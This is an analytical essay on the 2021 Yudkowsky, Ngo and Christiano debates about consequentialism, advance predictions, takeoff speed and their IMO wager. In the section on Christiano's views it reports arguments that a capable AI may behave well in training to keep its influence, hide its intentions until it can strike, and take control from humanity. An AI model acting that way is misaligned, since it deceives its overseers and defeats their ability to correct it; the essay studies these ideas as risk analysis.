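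They then tried to settle what counts as a prediction. Ngo said probability theory had led to successful new predictions, such as most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky said he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, including optimal stopping algorithms, which work out when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought that would be too easy, and not very relevant to what happens inside an AGI.

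A reader of the log proposed a similar example, reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Much of that field uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the best expected value among the states that can follow. If a state gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose between next states worth 5 and 3, it is worth 6. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted to think about it more. The example shows that expected utility is useful for building agents, but Yudkowsky claims that a similar structure will appear in systems whose designers didn't put it there.

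### What facts already known can show

Yudkowsky is right that a fact can support a theory even if the fact was known first. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, about 43 arcseconds a century. This was strong evidence because his equations gave that number and he couldn't have adjusted them to give a different one.

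Expected utility is much more adjustable when you apply it to people, because you can choose their utilities after seeing what they did. If a trader evades a regulation, you can say he wanted the money more than he feared the fine, and if he obeys it, you can say the opposite. The theory rules something out only once you hold a person's preferences fixed, as with the orange trader's exchange rate.

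Yudkowsky's examples are also weak evidence in this dispute because they count against the idea that people act at random, which Ngo didn't believe either. If two people both expect traders to look for loopholes, finding one who does gives neither a reason to adopt the other's view. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether an AI able to do difficult science would also be a dangerous planner, and knowing that people want things doesn't settle that question.

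But Ngo's demand can be applied unfairly. Later in the session he asked what Yudkowsky thought of an essay in which Paul Christiano argued for more gradual AI progress. Yudkowsky asked in return whether Ngo had checked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. He suspected that people raised this kind of criticism very selectively. He had also compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who tries to work out which way is north without first demanding an experimentally tested theory of forests, but who would be wrong to walk as confidently as if he had a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory that they were lost mattered. Both points are reasonable. A lack of successful predictions should lower confidence in a theory, but it doesn't make a rival theory with the same problem more likely.

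In the comments under the log, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was judging two kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and people came to trust it through results such as the discovery of Neptune. Probability theory is more like a tool for organising what we know. In his view, we should ask how we know that some real thing is close to the tool's abstraction, just as we would ask Newton why calculus applies to the planets rather than what calculus had achieved before.

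Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. Money flows through an economy, and an economy can be turbulent, but that doesn't mean fluid dynamics describes it. If the investor George Soros said that some event followed from his theory of reflexivity, Ngo couldn't tell whether it did. He had the same problem when Yudkowsky said that something followed from consequentialism. Advance predictions would help him distinguish a clear concept from an evocative metaphor, just as asking for a bet shows whether someone really expects what they claim.

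This version of the objection is better than the one Ngo gave in the chat because it explains why the timing matters. Someone who states a prediction before seeing the result can't adjust the reasoning to fit it. This version also allows for Yudkowsky's distinction, since even a tool needs rules that lead different people to the same answer when they use it.

A commenter called dxu was not persuaded, because Ngo had no specific account of where expected utility would fail. Dxu compared this to thermodynamics. Energy conservation follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, so a critic has to find a flaw in the derivation or in the laws, and can't just ask for more predictions. Ngo admitted that he had no such account, but he thought most theories that try to unify many fields are too vague even to be wrong. Dxu's comparison, like the one with perpetual motion, assumes a rigour that Yudkowsky's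 conclusion about AI doesn't have. Wentworth did answer the request for predictions with one about how bacteria use resources, which Ngo called a very useful example.

In an interview with Filan after the debate, Ngo said that he, Rohin Shah and others had tried hard to find the specific technical argument about utility functions, and he had concluded that there wasn't one. He had come to see utility functions as pointing towards a later theory that would explain intelligence and agency much more precisely. He compared this to the early stage of any scientific theory, when its proponent can only describe a set of intuitions and say that they are linked. If this is right, Yudkowsky may have had good reasons for his view even if he couldn't supply the predictions, but others would have little reason to be as confident in it as in a finished theory.

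### The prediction Yudkowsky did state

During the 14 September exchange, Yudkowsky gave one advance prediction. He said that if people train an AI that is otherwise "a large blob of layers" until it starts to solve lots of novel problems, it would tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible paths through time. By default, it would usually multiply these weights together, at least roughly, to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

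For example, an AI might have enough computing time to pursue only one of three plans:

| Plan | Value if it works | Chance that it works | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |

Yudkowsky's prediction is that the AI would choose B, whereas it would choose A if it considered only the value of success and C if it considered only the chance of success. A single choice proves little, but if you changed the values and chances many times, you could see whether the AI's choices followed the product of the two.

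Ngo didn't discuss the prediction, because he had asked for successful ones and nobody could check this one yet. It is still a real prediction, since an AI could solve many new problems without its choices following consistent weights. But it is loose, because Yudkowsky didn't say how many novel problems are enough, and "by default, usually, roughly" leaves room for exceptions. It also doesn't cover what the AI will value or whether it will resist people's control. An AI that weighed outcomes consistently might place a very high value on obeying its operators, so if the prediction came true, it would support only part of Yudkowsky's argument.

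### Ngo's own account

On 25 September Ngo shared a write-up of his own views, since he had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's. He began by noting that AIs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected. He expected this to continue, with AIs becoming superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research before AGI. As in the chats, Yudkowsky accepted this for proving theorems, even the unsolved Riemann hypothesis, but not for designing nanomachinery.

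Ngo also rejected a sharp division between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more real-world patterns, a system has to describe them abstractly and infer some parts from others, which gradually builds a model of the world. He acknowledged that this view "loses points for being post-hoc", because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI's GPT models. Yudkowsky accepted the description of memorising, but said it didn't follow that models built like GPT could keep going until they reached human depth.

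The most important part of the write-up is its account of why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to explain this by a sharp change in how our ancestors' brains worked. Ngo preferred an explanation that needed no major new algorithm, because the two species' brains are very similar and the change happened quickly. He argued that humans have bigger brains, small adaptations that make them better at learning from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. In his view, chimpanzees also have fairly general intelligence, but nothing directs it toward the skills needed for technology.

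Ngo explains the moon landing differently. He thinks people reached the moon because culture let them build up knowledge over many generations, which chimpanzees couldn't do. AIs learn from human culture from the start of training, so he did not expect them to make a similar jump later. The moon landing isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, because both were designed to account for it.

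Carl Shulman suggested that AI might have its own jumps in ability, for instance if making fewer errors at each step allowed it to complete long chains of reasoning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. An AI could therefore improve suddenly on long tasks without any new source of culture.

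Ngo listed several predictions that followed from his account, but most of them concerned cases nobody could test soon. He predicted that chimpanzees with human-like adaptations for cultural learning, raised in a human culture, could do a range of manual jobs. The case of Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, gave some support, though Ngo thought such results were very uncertain and probably biased towards positive findings. He also predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions, even if it answered them as well as people do, would find acting in the world almost as hard as chimpanzees find science. Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, thought predicting the world and influencing it were probably much more similar than that. This prediction bears most directly on the dispute, because Yudkowsky expected both to rely on the same abilities.

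Ngo expected the greatest danger to come from AIs trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments. He thought such training was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals arrives slowly and realistic artificial environments are hard to build, and that AIs trained on limited tasks would change the situation first. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, because he thought setting a hard problem usually takes less work than building something that solves it. They disagreed about the order of events, as they had over self-improvement, and later developments could show who was right.

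Ngo had also said that Yudkowsky offered no compelling alternative explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture, but that listing the capabilities that GPT-like systems lacked would help people build AGI. An outsider can't tell whether someone is withholding a good explanation or doesn't have one. But Yudkowsky could predict what AI systems would do without explaining how to build them.

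Ngo ended the write-up by saying that Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he had expected. But he had raised his estimate of AI risk because he had become less optimistic about governments' ability to deal with it.

### Looking for a test in science

In a later conversation about scientific reasoning, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions around 2008–2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his model wasn't supposed to let him make such predictions except in rare cases. But he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it.

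Ngo argued that narrow AI would probably become better at research than the least able people before AGI arrived. Those people and Einstein have very similar brains, so he thought it would be odd if narrow AI got stuck in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck below both. Ngo called this a strong prediction and looked for an experiment to test it.

Ngo proposed giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as whether printing money raises inflation. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said that for a fair comparison, the person should read perhaps 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing similar ones. He also thought that writing sensible sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's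 arithmetic did.

Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that it could do this by repeating arguments from the internet, without being able to do science. He also didn't rule out narrow AI writing papers that got good reviews, because he had little trust in peer review. Ngo found these answers reasonable, but pointed out that they made it harder to find a test on which the two would predict opposite results.

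They made more progress when Ngo asked what kind of thinking inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky said that an AI would have to abandon generalisations that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, and work out which questions to ask. It would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where nobody could simulate a billion training examples. He then asked why something that powerful wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans. Ngo found Yudkowsky's account of the work fairly persuasive. It made a sharp jump to general intelligence seem more plausible to him, but it also made AGI seem further away, which would leave more time to use narrow AI.

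Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4, then unreleased, would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and he gave largely the same answer for a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training. He couldn't absolutely rule out people finding a way to do science with shallow thinking within five years, for example by having a system think 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. But if an AI did start to do science, he would ask whether its shallow patterns had added up to deep ones. That is a fair question, but it means that good papers alone couldn't refute him. Someone would also need a way to tell whether the system's thinking was deep without relying on its success at science.

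Ngo also made the advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky too thought that mathematics was shallower than science, so the prediction didn't distinguish their views.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how discovery works. Ngo described two possibilities. Scientists might have to pursue hypotheses and tests deliberately, or discovery might depend mostly on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' real-world consequences. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false. He said the flashes come to people who have been looking in the right places, guided by intuitions trained by past success and failure. He compared this to the hands of a watch, which move at different rates but share a battery and a timing mechanism.

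Ngo thought this was probably true of human scientists, but perhaps only because evolution hadn't optimised people much for science. It had prepared them better for sport, where a coach can decide what to practise while the player acts almost entirely on trained intuition. If AI research could work this way, people might choose the goals and the AI might supply the insights without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky's reply about trained intuitions doesn't rule this out, because the training that gives a system good hunches about chemistry need not give it goals about the rest of the world.

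## Christiano's view that deep understanding needs a visible record

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that scientists rely on intuitions trained by past success and failure. Paul Christiano wanted to know what had trained Yudkowsky's. His question was about Yudkowsky himself, so it avoided the dispute with Ngo over what expected utility theory should predict. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky understood something about intelligence that most researchers had missed, an outsider should be able to find some sign of it.

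Christiano explained this most fully in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's published list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He thought much of the list rested more on intuitions that Yudkowsky felt the evidence supported than on arguments Yudkowsky could state. Christiano had seen little of that evidence, so he asked where it might have come from.

Yudkowsky's understanding might have come from watching the world. If the previous 20 years gave him a lot of evidence for his way of thinking, he should be able to state systematically better predictions than people who think differently. If there are no such predictions, Christiano wrote, we should be very sceptical that those years taught him so much, or at least ask for an explanation.

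The intuitions might also have come from working through arguments. After years of proving things, a mathematician can have a good sense of which theorems are true without any experimental data. But if two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it by looking for a proof. In the same way, Christiano thought Yudkowsky should write out his arguments and answer legitimate objections to them. He added that Yudkowsky had no record of showing understanding by other means, such as completing technological projects. He thought this was fine but that it made predictions or careful arguments more necessary.

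None of this implies that Yudkowsky is wrong. Christiano called Yudkowsky's track record "impossible to assess" and thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated it in hindsight. He thought two of Yudkowsky's predictions about science had gone badly: that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry. But two examples chosen by a critic don't establish an overall track record, and neither concerns how an AI would plan.

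Ngo agreed with much of this in a comment under Christiano's post. He thought Yudkowsky would have found his own ideas easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. That is too strict as a general rule, since chess players and radiologists can be right without being able to explain why. Ngo suggested that people who found the intuitions compelling should study toy models or break consequentialism into parts instead of defending it in general terms.

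### What Christiano accepts about dangerous AI

Christiano's complaint about evidence is separate from his views on AI, where he agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thinks there is probably no reward function, at least of the kind current training methods could use, that he'd be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize.

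He also accepts the danger of deception, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI may behave well in training regardless of its goals, because scoring well preserves its influence over the world. He expects training to teach an AI to model the consequences of its actions more reliably than it teaches a habit of being nice. In the March 2022 public question session, he said that a safety method that fails at higher levels of ability typically works until the AI can outsmart its overseers.

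Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much follows from this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about the deep nature of consequentialism "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions" and says the resulting claims are wildly overconfident. He makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's account of how AIs behave in situations unlike their training. He says many of the points are roughly right but too loose to support several steps of inference. To be 95% sure of an argument with five independent steps, you need to be about 99% sure of each one.

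Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must correctly align the first AI that could kill them, with no second try. The most important step he rejects in Yudkowsky's argument is that people can learn nothing useful from experiments before then. He expects developers to keep training AIs as their abilities gradually increase, so there should be no single leap from weak systems to very strong ones. Training also rewards AIs for doing impressive things, which makes it hard for one to conceal its abilities for long. Before an AI can design nanotechnology, people should therefore have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

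Yudkowsky had partly answered this in September 2021, when he argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what its actions mean would wait, because it would expect to be caught, while one able to hide everything would strike. Training does reward an AI for displaying its abilities, but it also rewards the appearance of obedience, so people might see the abilities coming and still miss the intention. Christiano responds that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they won't get to the later problems, but if they succeed, they can study those as well.

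Christiano also doubts that evolution is a good guide to training, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If people were bred to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks they would probably have both traits across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding, it might keep working far beyond that range. He thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is workable, since society as a whole has put very little effort into the problem.

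These disagreements are about AI and would remain even if Yudkowsky had an excellent forecasting record. Christiano says he states most of them without argument. By his own standard, a reader can't tell from his list either whether he or Yudkowsky is right about deception.

### The search for a bet

Christiano had been trying to get predictions from Yudkowsky since the evening of 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky had just written a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. In the essay, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, he thought the basic technology for AGI more or less existed already and needed steady scaling up. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build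 AGI yet, and that it would probably surprise people and then become world-changing very quickly.

In the commentary, Yudkowsky said that people who accept arguments like Christiano's are unprepared for events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that you can only say this if you have made predictions yourself. He thought that, as far as Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015–2020, they had been much more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on 2025. Yudkowsky said events in those years had gone further in his direction than he had expected when he debated Hanson, and he counted that underestimate as his own mistake.

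They first tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He said he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth curve, but they couldn't find a fair way to define smoothness. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition could keep revenue low even if the product became far more useful.

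In November, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a system that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas he understood that DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. He said that, if true, this looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. But MuZero had also reached higher scores, and the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match EfficientZero's scores. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements, so another fourfold improvement wasn't startling.

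Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why the conversation hadn't paused when the estimate fell to a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, and that a fourfold gain over two years was normal. DeepMind then published similar work, as one would expect if outsiders had not really pulled ahead. Yudkowsky said Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning some credit for giving what happened a higher probability. The episode supports Christiano's complaint, because Yudkowsky had announced a refutation before checking what Christiano's view ruled out. But the episode was about how quickly algorithms improve, and both men called it a small update.

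They also discussed whether an artist who spoke no English could work with an English-speaking client through machine translation in 2024. Christiano's median guess was that live text translation would be about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing quickly. He thought Google would probably lead and make little money from it. Yudkowsky also expected translation to become good without being very profitable, and said that boring predictions are often good ones on his view too.

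Yudkowsky attributed these failures to his theory being most informative about a late stage. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, 1,000 neutrons will dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, they will grow to about 22 million. You could watch the factor rise to 0.999 and see nothing dramatic, even if your theory of what happens above 1 were correct.

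His other comparison was with human evolution. An investor who paid to improve whichever animal ran fastest would have backed cheetahs for almost all of human history, because people needed a great deal of general intelligence before they could build anything faster. Christiano thought this measured the wrong thing. He cared about when AIs would replace people in designing better robots, not when an AI would make a better robot itself. He expected AI to become very valuable for research years before it could take over. An AI that replaced the designers sounded to Yudkowsky like the end of the world or something that came after it.

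They expected different things but couldn't agree on how to measure the difference. Christiano wanted to ask when AI would double the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of that progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously important. They also considered a bet on world output growing by 10% in one year. Christiano thought this very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said it would look like Christiano's view coming true, but the bet gave Yudkowsky no way to win until the world ended.

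### The Olympiad wager

They did agree on one test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out forecasts the two had made in November 2021. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at a contest from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included the normal time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

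No money was at stake. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, where one bit means that the winner had given the result twice the probability that the loser had:

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can win gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI can win gold | 92% | 84% | About ⅛ bit to Christiano |

Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. He moved this to a footnote because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He had already raised his own estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

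Winning gold also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, while the other years required five. A commenter under the wager who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points in 2015, because five of that year's problems suited machines. Christiano agreed that an AI with four chances might get an easy year. He was more confident that machines would fail to solve the hardest problems.

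In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved the same five IMO problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this provided little information about progress, because AI systems could already solve problems as hard as those five. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, and neither model solved it. The results therefore went against Christiano's forecast about gold but not his separate forecast about the hardest problem.

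The wager was harder to judge than the result suggests. Yudkowsky had stood by his 16% probability for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He chose those words because the official challenge required developers to publish their AI's code before the contest, which he thought could disqualify a system that was good enough. But Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he hoped both the bet and the market would use his wording because it was more precise. Traders there disagreed about how strictly to read the wording and wanted a clear statement from either man.

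After the July announcements, one reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standard, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. A later commenter reported that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". If so, Yudkowsky won his one bit. He deserves credit for that, but a 16% forecast still means the event probably won't happen, and events rated 8% likely should happen about one time in twelve.

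Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the sudden kind Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to 50%. He might also raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, so he considered the result fairly significant evidence about the speed of progress.

Christiano thought the result of the bet couldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems with AI and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also wrote that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, partly because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI might prove even the Riemann hypothesis by shallow means. Yudkowsky's theory is therefore consistent with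 a failure to win a gold medal, and with a win whether or not the winning system plans towards outcomes in the world. The bet could affect the argument about danger only indirectly, since faster progress would leave people less time to learn from weaker systems.

### Replies to the demand for a record

Yudkowsky disputed that he had refused to name tests. In a comment under the wager, he pointed out that he had already listed outcomes that seemed more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, or the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano said he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before people had faced the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but it would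 be very hard for Yudkowsky to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended, so the terms would have to pay him when the end looked close.

Yudkowsky also objected to being judged by a short run of forecasts. If progress is usually slow but occasionally jumps, someone who predicts slow progress will score slightly better most weeks, but someone who expects jumps will more than make up the difference once every year or two. This is a fair point, but scoring forecasts this way requires a long list of them written down beforehand, and Yudkowsky often preferred to say that the future is mostly hard to predict.

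In the March 2022 session, some participants defended Yudkowsky by asking optimists for a different kind of record, a detailed description of at least one hopeful future. Someone who lists attractive features separately may not notice that they can't occur together. Similarly, pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that one number can be both. Christiano answered that he had a complete picture of the future, and that it included probabilities for a much broader set of questions than Yudkowsky's did. The request is reasonable, since others can check a detailed story for contradictions. But a consistent story can still be false, and pessimistic stories need the same check. Christiano had said he couldn't tell whether there was a realistic picture of AI development behind Yudkowsky's story.

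Christiano's preferred test also has a weakness. He offered to bet on almost any question about machine learning and expected to win, but a person can win such bets by following the field closely. He acknowledged this problem when he worried that differences in specialist knowledge would affect the results if Yudkowsky could choose arbitrary things to predict. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well might still be wrong about whether a powerful AI would deceive its operators.

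The other half of Christiano's demand is harder to answer. If Yudkowsky's theory applies mainly to a stage that AI hasn't reached, little in the last 20 years could have tested it, and his confidence has to come from arguments. Christiano agrees that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning about alignment, because they can build valuable AI products without solving it. He sees that as a reason to write out the arguments in enough detail for critics to examine each step.

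## Whether the idea was misunderstood or understood and rejected

Writing the argument out in more detail, as Christiano wanted, would help people who had failed to follow it more than people who had followed it and thought it was wrong. On 8 September, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky was trying to steer him away from thinking either that he understood the idea and could therefore reject it, or that the idea made no sense because the explanation had made no sense to him. Yudkowsky said he worried more about people who give up one perpetual motion machine and then invent another. But Ngo's guess points to a real difficulty, because people can say they aren't convinced whether they misunderstood an argument or understood and rejected it.

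There are at least four possible reasons Ngo remained unconvinced. He may have lacked the background to see the pattern, as Yudkowsky thought. The two men may have used "consequentialism" to mean different things. A live chat may have been a bad way to discuss the subject. Or Ngo may have understood the claim and disagreed with it.

If Ngo lacked the background to understand Yudkowsky's idea, he should have kept getting new cases wrong after getting earlier ones right. If the word "consequentialism" was ambiguous, much of the dispute should disappear once both men describe a case without it. If the chat format caused the failure, written follow-ups should have repaired the damage. If they really disagreed, the disagreement should remain even after one of them states the other's view and the other accepts the statement as correct.

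### The cat and the mouse

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent about twenty minutes of the 8 September session discussing the example of a cat. Ngo said that the visual cortex recognises patterns and doesn't search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no whole animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then asked whether non-human animals search for such results at all. Yudkowsky answered that a cat has to find movements that end with it catching a mouse. He admitted that he was asking himself how anyone could look at a cat and not see this. Ngo said he did see something when he looked at a cat, but didn't know how well it matched Yudkowsky's concepts.

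Ngo tried to find out where in the cat the consequentialism was. He suggested that the motor cortex works like the visual cortex in reverse, turning a high-level signal such as "grab that cup" into the firing of motor neurons. Most of the consequentialism would then lie between the two. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because he thought the motor cortex might pass signals on to the cerebellum. Ngo offered to include the cerebellum, but Yudkowsky also doubted the question itself, warning that someone could inspect every neuron this way and never find any consequentialism.

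Yudkowsky was thinking of the cat's whole causal history, including the past failures that had shaped its brain. On this account, a part of the brain such as the visual cortex belongs to the mouse-catching loop if and only if failures to catch mice adjust it. Similarly, when a locksmith files a key to fit a lock, all the cuts fit because the locksmith removed whatever didn't, even though no part of the key searches for the shape of the lock.

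Ngo was asking which part of the cat is currently doing the search, while Yudkowsky was explaining why its parts agree. This supports the ambiguous-concept explanation, and the confusion cleared up quickly. In his summary of 10 September, Ngo wrote that the cat learns from catching or missing mice, and that this doesn't make it a pure consequentialist but gives it many traits that point in the same direction. Yudkowsky corrected the sentences around this passage, for example changing evolution from "one source" of consequentialism to "the ultimate source". He didn't change the account of the cat, so Ngo seems to have passed the paraphrase test on this case.

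Yudkowsky did not directly answer a related question. Ngo described writing a poem while planning only a few words ahead, which produces a long, polished poem even though the writer has considered very few alternatives. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever its details. Ngo then asked about a distinction between selection, which compares many options, and control, which steers a single process as it goes, and whether a footballer dribbling a ball was searching too. Yudkowsky's next message was about the paperclip time machine. He would probably have said that the footballer was searching, but Ngo had to infer that.

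### Two readings of "you"

On 14 September, Ngo misunderstood a remark of Yudkowsky's about honour. In the exchange about the agent that turns down money, Yudkowsky had said that honour might be something "you can see as" helping to steer towards a destination. He meant that an observer could see it that way, but Ngo took "you" to mean the agent. On that reading, Yudkowsky was claiming that honourable people know what their honour is for. Ngo's example of the instinct not to kill would be a good objection to that claim, but it doesn't count against what Yudkowsky meant.

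Ngo and Yudkowsky took twelve minutes to notice the misunderstanding. Meanwhile, Ngo argued that people can pursue goals in a new environment only if they can reflect on how they pursue goals, or if the new environment is much like the old one. Yudkowsky called this false because the pattern that makes human behaviour coherent is simple, so it carries over even to only weakly similar environments. He also wondered why Ngo kept mentioning reflection. When Ngo worked out what had happened, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have thought to expect that much competence from an agent that wasn't a superintelligence.

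Ngo and Yudkowsky had already had a similar misunderstanding. On 8 September, Ngo had asked how much the dangerous properties depend on an agent explicitly reasoning about utility functions. Yudkowsky called such reflection a possible later stage. He said that before then, an agent faces problems hard enough that the parts of its thinking have to work well together. Ngo still mentioned awareness of utility functions in his summary, and Soares flagged this as a probable miscommunication in his notes of 12 September. Two days later, Ngo read "you" in a way that fit the earlier misunderstanding.

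Ngo's confusion returned in a new case after someone had corrected it, as one would expect if he lacked the background. But Yudkowsky had used "you" for the agent earlier in the session, when he said that you will have money pumped out of you unless you weigh possible futures, so anyone might have made the same mistake.

Yudkowsky and Ngo still didn't agree after the correction. Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo's objection had been that an AI might not know what consequentialism is, in which case he might have accidentally refuted it. Ngo said that hadn't been his objection. They moved on without returning to whether people need reflection to pursue goals in new environments, a question unrelated to the pronoun.

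### The planner for hypothetical situations

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed more about the hypothetical planner than their words suggested. Yudkowsky said that Ngo's planner was a coherent thing to build and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous".

Yudkowsky had several reservations about a system that plans for hypothetical situations, besides how easy it would be to give it the real world as input. Training on hypothetical situations might produce a system that cares about more than those situations, just as natural selection for reproductive fitness produced people who don't explicitly aim at it. A plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in an imagined situation might also harm the actual operators.

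Soares suggested that some listeners would still see a difference between the planner, which only describes plans, and the frightening consequentialist, which carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference but said one line of code could remove it. Ngo said Soares had put one of Ngo's own points nicely, and nobody disputed what the system would do.

In his summary, Ngo defined consequentialism as having problem-solving skills and using them to choose actions that achieve goals. His planner has the skills but doesn't use them this way. Yudkowsky thought any system that outputs plans good enough to reach an outcome is doing consequentialist work, even the paperclip time machine, which has no skills in the ordinary sense. They could have settled this part of the dispute by agreeing to call the planner's plans consequentialist, but not the planner itself.

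Yudkowsky and Ngo would still have disagreed about how much safety the difference provides. Yudkowsky joked that he could write a perfectly safe program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, by having it print a message telling Ngo to go and save it. A useful plan has to be one that people couldn't easily have thought of, and Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the work of finding such a plan.

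Ngo agreed that for extremely capable systems one has to reason mainly from the work they do. But he was talking about systems just capable enough to plan and do research better than humans. He thought training might still influence how such a system did its work, and he wondered how much of the disagreement was about where he and Yudkowsky placed humans on the capability scale they were both using.

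They disagreed in the same way about people. Ngo pointed out that people depart from the consequentialist pattern in many ways, and that their goals, styles of reasoning and willingness to conform vary with their culture. He thought the first AIs above human level might depart from it just as much, in directions that training encouraged. Yudkowsky thought such departures already begin to fade among the most capable people. His example was John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions and whose interests extended beyond a narrow specialty to politics.

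In a later comment, Ngo called this one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's argument and regretted not pursuing it. He had a point, since von Neumann could study utility functions without pursuing his own goals more consistently than other people. Here Ngo understood Yudkowsky's argument and rejected it.

### The dispute over "key" ideas

Many of Yudkowsky's objections to summaries were about emphasis. Ngo had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping. Yudkowsky wanted "a concept" instead, and said the list of such concepts seemed endless. He was puzzled that Ngo so often took whatever Yudkowsky had just mentioned to be the key thing.

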